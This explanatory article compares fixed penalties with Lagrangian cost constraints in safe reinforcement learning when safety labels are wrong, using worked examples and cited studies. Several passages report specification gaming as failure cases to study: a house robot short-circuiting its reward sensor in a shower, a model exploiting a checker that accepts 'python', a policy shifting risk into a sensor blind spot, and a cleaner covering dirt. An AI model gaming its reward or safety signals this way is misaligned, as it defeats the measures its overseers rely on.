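# Is safety learned through a separate constraint more fragile than safety folded into the reward when the safety labels are wrong?

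## What does it mean to keep safety separate from the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The rule it uses to pick an action in each situation is its policy. Engineers train robots, heating controllers and language models this way. In most of these uses some behaviour is unsafe, and avoiding it tends to lower the reward. For example, a careful robot is slower, and a careful chatbot turns down requests that a user wanted answered. Designers commonly handle this in one of two ways. They can subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward at a constant rate, which gives the system one number to maximise. Or they can record unsafe behaviour as a separate number, called the cost, and require the average cost to stay under a limit.

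Both designs need a person, a sensor or a program to label which behaviour was unsafe. Some of these cost labels are wrong because people disagree, sensors fail and programs have bugs. It is not obvious which design loses more safety as a result.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe learning, was introduced with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine at the start and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a separate constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The car's earnings are the reward, its collisions are the cost, and the acceptable collision rate is the cost limit.

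### The constrained problem and the moving fine

The mathematical form of a task with a cost limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds a cost and a limit d. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, give the simple case of a robot that earns more reward the closer it is to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 each time it hits an obstacle. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_C(π) for its average total cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as:

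maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to the average across drives, so one drive can end in a crash without breaking the limit if enough others end without a crash.

The fixed penalty has no d in it. It picks a weight w and asks for the policy that solves:

maximise J_R(π) − w·J_C(π)

The usual method for the constrained problem looks very similar. It uses the Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a limit into part of the objective:

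J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training looks for the policy that makes this expression as large as possible, and for the weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, that makes it as small as possible. For any given λ the term λd is the same for every policy, so it has no bearing on which policy comes out best. The policy simply trains on reward minus λ times cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, and at that moment it is in the same position as a policy under a fixed penalty. The difference is that λ moves:

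λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the car's limit is two collisions a year and its current policy has four. With η = 0.1, the multiplier goes up by 0.2, and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding collisions. If the car then has no collisions, the multiplier comes down by 0.2. The max(0, ·) stops the multiplier from going negative, which would reward the car for crashing. Primal-dual training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, where the multiplier stays at its starting value.

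J_C(π) can only be estimated during training. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which applies the method to teams of agents, describes the formula as an idealised template and notes that practical algorithms use estimates from samples. The update therefore compares d with a tally of cost labels from recent behaviour. Primal-dual training uses cost labels both in the number that the policy maximises and in the comparison that changes λ, whereas a fixed penalty uses them only in the number being maximised.

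Papers use these terms loosely. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaner that could score well by covering up dirt, and a "constrained" version of the training that subtracts a cost for doing so. But the multiplier on that cost is constant and the training never compares the cost with a limit, so the method is a fixed penalty.

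### Why the two designs can have the same solution

The best value of the multiplier for a given limit d, written λ*, is the amount of reward the policy must give up for each further unit of cost it avoids, starting from that limit. It is also the slope at d of the trade-off curve, which plots the highest reward attainable at each level of cost.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best reward attainable under the limit. They assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit is the problem's safety margin, or Slater margin. The main step of the proof is that any two policies can be averaged in any proportion, meaning that some third policy has the resulting reward and cost. The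 trade-off curve therefore has no dents, and a straight line with the right slope touches it at every point. According to Paternain and colleagues, fixed weights and cost limits trace the same curve.

With correct labels and perfect training, a fixed penalty with w = λ* and a separate constraint with limit d can produce the same policy. If one of them is more fragile, the reason must be that wrong labels affect a fixed weight differently from one that changes during training, or that one method is worse at finding its solution.

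However, setting w to λ* may not single out the best permitted policy, because policies often tie at that weight. Suppose reckless driving earns the car a reward of 10 a year with four collisions, careful driving earns 6 with none, and the limit is again two collisions. The best permitted policy drives each way half of the time, earning 8 a year with two collisions. The weight λ* is (10 − 6)/4 = 1. At w = 1, reckless driving scores 10 − 4 = 6, careful driving scores 6, and so does every mixture of the two, so maximising the score gives no reason to choose the equal mixture. At w = 0.9 reckless driving scores highest, and at w = 1.1 careful driving does.

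This is a general feature of CMDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that a task with a single reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, whereas a task with a limit may need a policy that picks at random. When it does, the constrained solution is one of infinitely many policies that are equally good at λ*, and some of the others break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, which no fixed weighting of the two requirements can ensure. A moving multiplier produces a sequence of policies that meet the requirement on average, without settling on one that meets it on its own. This is one reason multipliers oscillate.

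In some cases the curve does have dents. Ramirez and colleagues construct a small optimisation problem, outside reinforcement learning, in which the limit has no effect at any weight below 1, the solution overshoots the limit at a heavy loss at any weight above 1, and no weight puts the solution exactly on the limit. Within reinforcement learning, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the equality proved by Paternain and colleagues can fail when a policy has to work under several possible versions of its environment.

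A more ordinary difficulty is that λ* depends on the environment. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, studied heating and ventilation control, where the cost of keeping every room within a comfortable range varies by building and climate. On 48 new buildings, the penalty weight that did best in 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than a hard limit, and in Phoenix it scored 11.6% worse. Their controller planned with a model of the building instead of learning by trial and error, but the math of the penalty weight is the same. A fixed penalty can therefore miss its target even when every label is correct, because w no longer matches λ*. An experiment on wrong labels has to separate this failure from those caused by the labels.

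### Labels, models and optimisation

Designers can separate safety from the reward at three stages. Labellers can judge safety separately from usefulness. Developers can then fit a separate model to the safety labels to score how unsafe a behaviour is. Finally, the optimisation can keep that score under a limit instead of subtracting a fixed multiple of it from the reward. In a robot simulator, a program usually computes the score directly, so only the third stage involves a choice. With language models, developers can keep safety separate at some stages and merge it at others.

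*Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models on human judgements, keeps safety separate from helpfulness in the labels, the models fitted to them, and the training objective. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons, and training then raises reward under a limit on cost. Another method, BFPO, separates only the labels. According to *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), it combines the helpfulness and safety labels in a single training objective.

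*TherapyGym* (2026), a project on therapy chatbots, falls between the two approaches because it measures safety separately but includes it in the reward as a fixed penalty. It scores therapeutic skill and four kinds of safety violation, then subtracts the violations from the skill score at a constant weight. The developers tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and chose 0.1. With no penalty, the violation rate rose from 0.13 to 0.43, while weights of 0.2 and 1 often drove the total reward below zero early on and made training unstable.

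Comparisons of the two approaches often change more than one thing at once. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) compares ordinary training on a single kind of preference with Safe RLHF on two kinds. The labels, the models and the optimisation all differ between the two arms, so a better result for Safe RLHF cannot be attributed specifically to the constraint. A useful test of fragility would keep the labels and the fitted models the same and change only how the optimiser uses them.

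The stages also help separate label errors from other errors. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) traces many violations to the learned estimate of future cost, which tends to be too low. This underestimation can happen even when every label is right.

### How labels go wrong

Let c be the real cost of a piece of behaviour. The table shows what the label reports in its place.

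| Kind of error | Measured cost | In the case of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | c plus a random amount that averages out to nothing | The impact sensor reads too high on some days and too low on others |
| Offset error | c + b, with the same b for all behaviour | The log adds one collision to every year's total |
| Scale error | k·c | Half of all collisions go unreported, so k = ½ |
| Random flips | Safe and unsafe change places with a fixed probability | A clerk now and then ticks the wrong box |
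| Blind spot | 0 for one kind of unsafe behaviour, whatever c is | The sensor does not cover the rear bumper |
| Adversarial change over time | Whatever an opponent chooses, and the choice can change during training | Someone rewrites the log each week after seeing how the car drove |

More data corrects for only zero-mean noise. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that the measured signal is right on average in their main guarantee about the moving multiplier. The errors in every other row of the table can violate that assumption.

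Random flips in the safety labels do not average out. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe flips with two error rates, one for each direction. For cost labels, let p be the chance that a safe act is labeled unsafe and q the chance that an unsafe act is labeled safe. If a share c of all acts is unsafe, the share labeled unsafe will on average be p + (1 − p − q)c, which differs from c by an offset, p, and a scale factor, 1 − p − q. With both error rates at 10%, a policy that is unsafe 5% of the time appears unsafe 14% of the time.

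Blind spots also differ from randomly missing collision reports because training can find a driving style that causes only the type of collision the sensor misses. When reports go missing at random, no driving style can keep all its collisions from being counted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the equivalent problem with rewards, in which a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and yields the maximum reward.

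Gaps in the labels can also make a safety model too cautious, rather than causing it to miss dangers. A model fitted to the labels has to extrapolate to situations without examples, and it may classify them as unsafe. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports a test with a planning algorithm whose safety model was trained on data from only half of the workspace. The robot stopped short of its goal because the model predicted dangers that did not exist. Adding random noise to exact distance measurements had the same effect.

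Researchers can avoid the problem of wrong labels by using the benchmark's own cost function to label the data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) openly does this to study its algorithm without labeller error. That is reasonable for its purpose, but such results provide little evidence about how fragile a method is when the labels are wrong.

### Measuring fragility

The most important measure is the true violation, the amount by which the real cost exceeds the limit d. The measured cost is not a substitute, because primal-dual training pushes it towards d whether or not the labels are right. A policy trained on bad labels can therefore look fully compliant by the measured cost while its real cost exceeds the limit. Everitt and colleagues similarly judge an agent by the true reward it collects.

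Label errors can also make a policy too cautious. The true violation is then zero, and the damage appears as lost reward, which is the reward of the policy trained on correct labels minus the reward of the policy trained on wrong ones. Lost reward has to be read alongside the true violation, because a policy that breaks the limit often gets more reward than one that stays within it, which makes the loss negative.

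Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions. Spoor and colleagues trained ten runs of each method on simulated robot tasks. On one task, with a cost limit of 25, the basic moving multiplier finished with an average cost of 19.94 and a standard deviation of 7.73. The average is well within the limit, but a run one standard deviation above it would have a cost of 27.67, which exceeds the limit. The labels in that experiment were correct, so some spread exists even without label errors, and fragility is the increase in that spread when the labels get worse.

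For a fair comparison, the fixed penalty needs a weight that would meet the same limit if the labels were correct. Spoor and colleagues looked for such weights by training with 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and choosing the best for each limit. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 10, the weight they chose still gave an average cost of 11.39 with correct labels, which is 1.39 over the limit.

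## If training worked perfectly, which design would lose more safety to wrong labels?

Training can miss its target even when every label is correct, as it did with the button-pressing robot. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, this section assumes that training always finds the best policy for the numbers it receives. The shape of the trade-off curve then determines how much damage the wrong labels do. The example below is invented, and its figures come from algebra.

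### A worked example

Let the true cost c be the share of a car's trips that are unsafe, and suppose a policy with that cost can earn a reward of at most 2c − c². This maximum rises from 0 for a car that never drives unsafely to 1 for a car that always does. Its slope is 2 − 2c, so each further bit of risk adds less reward than the last.

The cost limit is 0.2, so at most one trip in five may be unsafe. The best permitted policy uses the whole allowance and earns a reward of 0.36. The slope of the reward at that point is 1.6, so λ* = 1.6, and the fixed penalty uses this weight. With correct labels, the fixed-penalty design maximises 2c − c² − 1.6c, which peaks at c = 0.2, so both designs choose the same policy.

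Offset errors, scale errors and random flips all turn the true cost c into a measured cost of b + kc, where b is an offset and k is a scale factor. Under the separate constraint, the policy takes as much risk as the measured limit allows, because reward rises with c all the way. It stops where b + kc = 0.2, so its true cost is:

c = (0.2 − b)/k

The fixed penalty leads to the policy that maximises 2c − c² − 1.6(b + kc). The slope of this expression is 2 − 2c − 1.6k, which is zero at:

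c = 1 − 0.8k

If a formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the policy stops at 0 or 1. The table applies the two formulas to several label errors, and its last column gives the value where the moving multiplier settles.

| Label error | Measured cost | True cost under the separate constraint | True cost under the fixed penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or zero-mean noise | c | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
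| Half of violations unreported | 0.5c | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Every violation counted twice | 2c | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Offset of +0.1 | c + 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Offset of −0.1 | c − 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Random flips of 10% | 0.1 + 0.8c | 0.125 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| Random flips of 20% | 0.2 + 0.6c | 0 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| Offset of +0.25 | c + 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | grows without bound |

When half of the violations go unreported, both designs break the limit, with a true violation of 0.20 under the constraint and 0.40 under the penalty. Random flips widen the gap. At a flip rate of 10%, the constrained car is safer than it needs to be, while the penalised car is unsafe on 36% of its trips. The constraint breaks the limit by more than the penalty does in only one row, where the labels undercount by a constant amount. This can happen if designers correct for an expected steady rate of false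 alarms by subtracting more from the tally than the false alarms add.

The constrained car's caution lowers its reward. It earns 0.23 instead of 0.36 when 10% of the labels are flipped, and nothing when 20% are flipped. The penalised car earns more than 0.36 in both cases because it takes more risk than the limit allows.

### Levels and differences

Under a fixed penalty, measured costs affect the policy only through their differences. If one way of driving has a true cost of 0.3 and another has a true cost of 0.1, an offset raises both measured costs equally, so the gap stays at 0.2. A scale error of one half reduces the gap to 0.1, and the penalty lowers the riskier option's score by only half as much as it should.

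This holds only if the offset is the same for every policy. A faulty sensor that adds a fixed amount per minute adds more to a long trip than to a short one, so a car under a fixed penalty could raise its score by ending trips early.

A separate constraint depends on the absolute level of measured cost because training compares that level with the allowance, d. If d is 0.2, an offset of 0.1 uses up half of it before the car does anything unsafe. Scale errors also move the solution, but the multiplier partly makes up for the smaller measured difference between safe and unsafe driving. When half of the violations go unreported, the multiplier rises from 1.6 to 2.4, so the effective penalty for each true violation is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, compared with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 under the fixed penalty.

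Random flips add an offset and reduce contrast. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the same formula for automatic checkers that mark a language model's answers right or wrong. The training they describe takes each answer's mark and subtracts the average mark for a group of answers to the same question. This removes the offset and leaves a contrast of 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Their survey of 58 studies found that random errors mostly slow learning, but can lower final accuracy when training time is limited.

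That tolerance does not carry over to a fixed penalty. A checker's mark is the whole reward, so multiplying it by 0.8 doesn't change which policy is best. Flipped cost labels shrink only the cost part of the score, which shifts the balance between reward and cost towards risk, and further training cannot correct this.

Under the constraint, the offset and the loss of contrast pull in opposite directions. With false alarms on a share p of safe acts and missed reports on a share q of unsafe acts, the true cost settles at:

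c = (d − p)/(1 − p − q)

This is below d whenever p(1 − d) is greater than qd, that is, when a policy exactly at the limit would produce more false alarms than missed violations. With equal error rates, this holds for every limit below one half. Most safety limits are far below one half because safe acts greatly outnumber unsafe ones, so symmetric flips make the constraint too cautious. Unequal rates can reverse the effect. With p at 2% and q at 20%, the constrained car ends at 0.23, slightly over the limit, and the penalised car ends at 0.38.

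The stricter the limit, the fewer false alarms it takes to make it impossible to meet. At d = 0.2, a flip rate above 20% is enough, because even a perfectly safe car then appears to break the limit. At d = 0.05, a rate above 5% is enough. The last row of the table shows the same failure with a pure offset. A car with no unsafe trips has a measured cost of 0.25, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier rises by 0.005 at every update and never stops. The car stays at zero true cost and zero reward. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution meets the constraint, which makes it a useful warning sign. A fixed penalty gives no such warning, but it doesn't need one here because it still produces the right policy.

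If half of all labels flip at random, half of all trips are labeled unsafe under every policy. The constraint's multiplier grows forever, but it multiplies a constant, so it can't favor safer driving. The labels give neither design any information about which trips were unsafe, so both cars lose their caution and drive unsafely on every trip.

### The multiplier as a price

Economists call the multiplier at the optimum a shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the best attainable value would improve if the constraint were relaxed. In the car example, raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the best reward from 0.3600 to 0.3759. This gain of 0.0159 is close to the multiplier, 1.6, times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

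*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the prediction is reliable only for small changes. Raising the limit to 0.30 gains 0.150, less than the 0.160 the multiplier predicts. Tightening it to 0.10 loses 0.170, more than predicted, because the curve is steeper at lower costs.

A small offset b has the same effect on the constrained car as tightening the limit by b, so it reduces reward by about the multiplier times b, or λ*b. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses this relation in its proofs, where the reward lost by shifting a limit is at most the multiplier times the shift. This bound is guaranteed only if the multiplier comes from the problem with the tighter limit. In the example, that multiplier is 1.8 at a limit of 0.10, so the loss can be at most 0.18,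 and the actual loss is 0.17.

The problem's safety margin limits how large λ* can be. λ* is at most the difference in reward between the best permitted policy and a safer policy, divided by how far the safer policy's cost lies below the limit. This holds because the trade-off curve bends downwards, so its slope at the limit cannot be greater than its average slope between the safer policy and the limit. In the example, the safest car has a cost of 0 and a reward of 0, so the bound is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8, a little above the true 1.6. A designer who knew only that reward cannot exceed 1 would get the looser bound 1/0.2 = 5.

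*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) caps the multiplier during training at a bound of this kind plus some slack. The paper's convergence proof relies on the cap, because without one the penalised cost could become arbitrarily large.

A multiplier cap well above what correct labels require can still be too low when labels are wrong. Suppose the designer of the car caps the multiplier at 1.8. If half of the violations go unreported, the multiplier needs to reach 2.4, but it stops at 1.8 and acts as a fixed penalty from then on. The true cost is then 0.55, close to the 0.60 under the ordinary fixed penalty and well above the 0.40 under the uncapped constraint.

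With the offset of 0.25, the same cap helps. The multiplier stops at 1.8 instead of growing without bound, and the car settles at a true cost of 0.10 and a reward of 0.19, whereas without the cap its reward would be zero. A high cap is therefore better when the designer expects missed violations, and a low one when the designer expects false alarms.

### When the ranking reverses

The constraint's advantage under scale errors depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the best reward at true cost c is now 3.2c − 4c², with the limit still at 0.2. The slope, 3.2 − 8c, is still 1.6 at the limit, so λ* and the fixed weight are unchanged. But the curve bends four times as sharply, and reward peaks at c = 0.4. Beyond that point, more risk lowers the car's reward.

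If half of the violations go unreported, the penalised car maximises 3.2c − 4c² − 0.8c and settles at c = 0.30. The constrained car settles at 0.40, the level of risk it would choose with no safety training. Its measured cost at that level is exactly 0.2, so the constraint appears to be satisfied and the multiplier falls to zero. The fixed penalty stays in place, and even at half strength it lowers the car's risk somewhat.

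In general, suppose the labels report a share k of violations, and write R′(c) for the slope of the trade-off curve at c. The constrained policy goes to d/k, as long as reward is still rising there. The penalised policy goes to the point where the slope has fallen to kλ*. The penalised policy ends up less safe if the slope at d/k is still above kλ*. Multiplying both sides by d/k turns this into a comparison between two points on the curve:

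(d/k)·R′(d/k) > d·R′(d)

If the inequality is reversed, the constraint loses more safety. In the first example, c·R′(c) rises from 0.32 at the limit to 0.48 at a cost of 0.4, so the penalty loses more safety. In the second example, it falls from 0.32 to 0, so the constraint loses more.

For small errors, the condition involves only the limit, the price and the curvature. If the labels miss a small share ε of violations, the true cost rises by about dε under the constraint and by about ελ*/|R″(d)| under the penalty, where R″(d) measures how fast the slope changes at the limit. The penalty is more fragile when:

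λ* > d·|R″(d)|

With 5% of violations unreported, the first curve gives 0.21 under the constraint and 0.24 under the penalty. The second curve lies on the boundary, since 1.6 = 0.2 × 8. On that curve, small errors affect the two designs almost equally, but as the errors grow, the constraint loses more safety than the penalty.

A strict limit favours the constraint. If the limit is zero, missing reports make no difference to the constraint, because half of zero is still zero, but a single false alarm makes the limit unreachable. The penalty is favoured when reward levels off just beyond the limit, because an underweighted penalty then has little extra reward to outweigh. Which case is typical depends on the task. Spoor and colleagues found that the slopes of measured curves vary between robot tasks and along a single curve.

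Random flips still push the penalised car over the limit on the second curve. It goes to 0.24 with 10% flips and 0.28 with 20%, while the constrained car goes to 0.125 and 0, as before. But the violations are much smaller than on the first curve, and the penalised car keeps most of its reward. A designer who cared about both safety and usefulness might well prefer the penalised car.

A similar condition appears in the economics of regulation. A regulator can put a price on pollution or limit its quantity, much as a designer can penalise unsafe behaviour or limit it. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, restates Martin Weitzman's 1974 result that when the regulator is unsure where the marginal benefit and marginal cost curves lie, their relative slopes determine which instrument works better. In Kang's own model, the regulator knows the average harm or benefit of consumption but not which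 consumers cause most of it. A quantity limit then protects best against the worst case, but knowing more about who causes the effect can make a uniform tax or subsidy the better choice.

The comparison with Weitzman's problem is weak in one respect. His regulator can observe the quantity being limited, so the limit holds however wrong the other estimates are. When cost labels are wrong, that quantity is itself mismeasured, so the limit may not hold.

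### Straight trade-off curves

If the reward curve is a straight line, a small label error can push the fixed-penalty policy to either extreme. Suppose reward is 1.6c, so λ* is 1.6 at every limit. With w = 1.6, reward and penalty cancel, and every policy scores zero, including the permitted one at c = 0.2. If 1% of violations go unreported, the score rises with c and the penalised car drives unsafely on every trip, whereas if the labels overcount by 1%, it never drives unsafely. The same errors move the constrained solution only from 0.2 to 0.202 and 0.198, respectively.

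The car with two ways of driving also has a straight trade-off curve. Reckless driving earned 10 a year with four collisions, careful driving earned 6 with none, and λ* was 1. A weight of 1.1 makes careful driving the best choice only if the labels catch more than about 91% of collisions. If they catch 90%, the effective weight is 0.99, reckless driving becomes the best choice, and collisions rise from none to four a year. Under a constraint with a limit of two, the same error raises collisions from 2 to 2.2 a year.

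A higher weight protects against unreported collisions. At w = 1.5, careful driving scores higher until a third of collisions go unreported. If a quarter go unreported, this car still has no collisions, while the constrained car has 2.7. The drawback is that the car never uses the two collisions it is allowed, so it earns 6 a year when it could earn 8. A fixed penalty can therefore be the safer design when its weight is well above λ*, until so many collisions go unreported that it fails all at once.

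Straight stretches are common in small problems. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied tasks with finitely many situations and actions. With one limit, some optimal policy chooses its action at random in at most one situation and always takes the same action in each of the others. As the limit changes within a range, only the odds in that situation need to change. Each range gives a straight stretch of the trade-off curve, and the stretches meet at corners. A smooth curve such as 2c − c² represents a task with so many policies that the stretches are very short.

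Under their result, a small offset changes the odds of one random choice in the constrained solution. They caution that continuity can fail in general, and that a small change in the limits can make a very different policy optimal. The fixed penalty has an advantage at a corner, where a range of weights leads to the same policy. A scale error has no effect there until it pushes the effective weight out of that range.

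Between the corners, policies tie at the correct weight, as the two ways of driving did. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained task into an ordinary one with a single reward. They note an exception for limits close to the highest or lowest attainable cost, where one of the two goals dominates and a single reward gives nearly the right policy.

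Ramirez and colleagues show how narrow the range of useful penalty weights can be. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When they used a moving multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid reached 70%. The task was ordinary classification with no label errors added, and they acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight that works.

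### Blind spots

The errors so far have applied equally to all unsafe behaviour. A blind spot hides only some of it, and does the most damage when the policy can move all its risks there. Suppose the car's sensor covers the front bumper but not the rear, and the car can earn the same reward by risking either. If it takes all its risks at the rear, the measured cost is zero, so the fixed penalty subtracts nothing and the moving multiplier falls to zero. Under either design, the car then drives unsafely on every trip and earns the full reward of 1.

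Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers made a checker of arithmetic answers wrongly accept responses containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit the error, and its share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker wrongly accepted such responses only half of the time, the model did not learn to exploit the error. These errors were in a reward, but a policy can exploit a missed safety violation in the same way under either design, because it is not penalised for the unsafe behaviour.

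If the car cannot swap one kind of risk for the other, the damage is smaller and no longer the same under both designs. Suppose front and rear risks each earn reward along the original curve, 2c − c², and their sum is limited to 0.4. With correct labels, both designs choose 0.2 of each, again with λ* = 1.6. If the rear sensor is then removed, rear risk rises to 1 in both designs because nothing discourages it. The fixed penalty still holds front risk at 0.2, for a total of 1.2. Under the constraint, the measured total drops to 0.2, so training lets front risk rise to the full limit of 0.4, for a total of 1.4.

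The constraint therefore does somewhat worse here, because rear risks no longer count toward the limit and front risks rise to fill it. Separate limits of 0.2 for front and rear would prevent this by keeping front risk at 0.2. The total would then be 1.2, the same as under the penalty. Rear risk would still be at its maximum, and neither a larger penalty weight nor a stricter limit on measured cost would lower it.

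## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and what does label noise add?

Training updates the policy in small steps, so the multiplier changes before the policy has reached the best version for its current value. Even when every label is correct, the policy and the multiplier can circle the solution without reaching it. Noisy labels then disturb a feedback loop that may already be unstable, whereas a fixed penalty has no such loop.

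### Circling with correct labels

Take the car with a straight trade-off curve, where a true cost of c earns a reward of 1.6c, the limit is 0.2 and λ* is 1.6. The Lagrangian, 1.6c − λ(c − 0.2), equals −(λ − 1.6)(c − 0.2) plus a constant. Write u for c − 0.2 and v for λ − 1.6. Gradient steps of size α then change the two gaps as follows:

u ← u − αv

v ← v + αu

Suppose the multiplier starts at the correct value, 1.6, but the cost starts at 0.25, over the limit of 0.2. The multiplier rises, which pushes the cost down. By the time the cost is back at 0.2, the multiplier is about 1.65, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then starts to fall, but by the time it is back at 1.6, the cost is well below the limit. The same thing then happens in the other direction.

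*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses the general version of this problem, called a bilinear saddle point. Each step multiplies the pair of gaps by a matrix with eigenvalues 1 ± iασ, where σ measures how strongly the policy and the multiplier affect each other. The imaginary part rotates the pair around the solution. The eigenvalues' magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²), is greater than 1, so each step also moves the pair further from the solution.

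With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, a full turn takes about 63 steps and the radius grows by about 37% per turn. After four turns, the car's cost has risen from 0.25 to about 0.375. At α = 0.01, a turn takes about 630 steps and the radius still grows, but by only 3%.

Whether the loop grows also depends on the order of the updates. The example updates both numbers from their old values. If the multiplier's update uses the new policy instead, the pair circles forever in a loop of about the same size.

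A bend in the trade-off curve damps the oscillation. On the curve 2c − c², each increase in cost adds less reward than the last, which pulls the cost back towards the solution. Let a be how much the cost falls when the multiplier rises by 1 and the policy has fully adapted. It equals 1 divided by the curvature of the trade-off curve, so a is 0.5 here. When the policy takes small steps and both updates use old values, the cost and multiplier spiral inward if ηa is below 1, where η is the multiplier's step size. A straight stretch has no curvature, so a is unlimited and no step size is small enough to make them spiral inward.

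Li and colleagues give a small example from language-model training, with one prompt and two possible answers. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second nothing, but the policy may choose the first at most 30% of the time. A penalty with a weight of 0.05 keeps the policy close to a reference policy that already chooses the first answer 30% of the time, so the reference policy is the solution. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary updates never settled. For this problem a is 0.3 × 0.7/0.05 = 4.2, so by the condition above the largest stable multiplier step is about 0.24. The failure depends on the step size as well as the method.

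### The average and the last policy

The car with two driving styles shows how training can meet the limit exactly on average when no single policy does. Reckless driving had four collisions a year, careful driving had none, the limit was two, and λ* was 1. Suppose η = 0.1 and training always finds the best style for the current multiplier. At λ = 0.9 the car drives recklessly and exceeds the limit by two collisions, so the multiplier rises to 1.1. The car then drives carefully and stays two collisions under the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.9. The average over training is exactly two collisions a year, but every policy has either four or none.

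In the circling example, points on opposite sides of the loop cancel when averaged. If the loop neither grows nor shrinks, then after ten turns the average of all points is off from the solution by at most about 4% of the loop's radius, although the latest point is still as far away as the first. The usual proofs for primal-dual training are about this average. They require the policy and the multiplier to stay within bounds, because the average does not settle either if the points spiral outward without limit.

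Deploying the average requires storing every policy from training and picking one at random for each use, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. The limit then holds only on average over the random picks, and a single pick may break it badly. Averaging the networks' parameters instead does not produce a network that behaves like the average of the policies, and Moskovitz and colleagues describe this shortcut as ineffective for deep networks. Developers normally deploy the last iterate, so that is the policy that needs to be safe.

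Published charts can also hide oscillation by averaging over training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked smooth when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker switched back and forth between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging would hide swings caused by bad labels just as well.

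### Making the last policy converge

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved that the last policy converges under two modified methods. Both methods still update the policy and the multiplier together, with the same step size.

Their regularised method adds friction to the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²)

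H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and τ sets the strength of the friction. The policy maximises this expression, so it gains a little by acting more randomly. The multiplier minimises it, so a large multiplier carries a charge. The multiplier's update becomes:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Each update now shrinks the multiplier slightly. In the circling example, applying the same shrinkage to both gaps makes the spiral turn inward when τ exceeds about half the step size.

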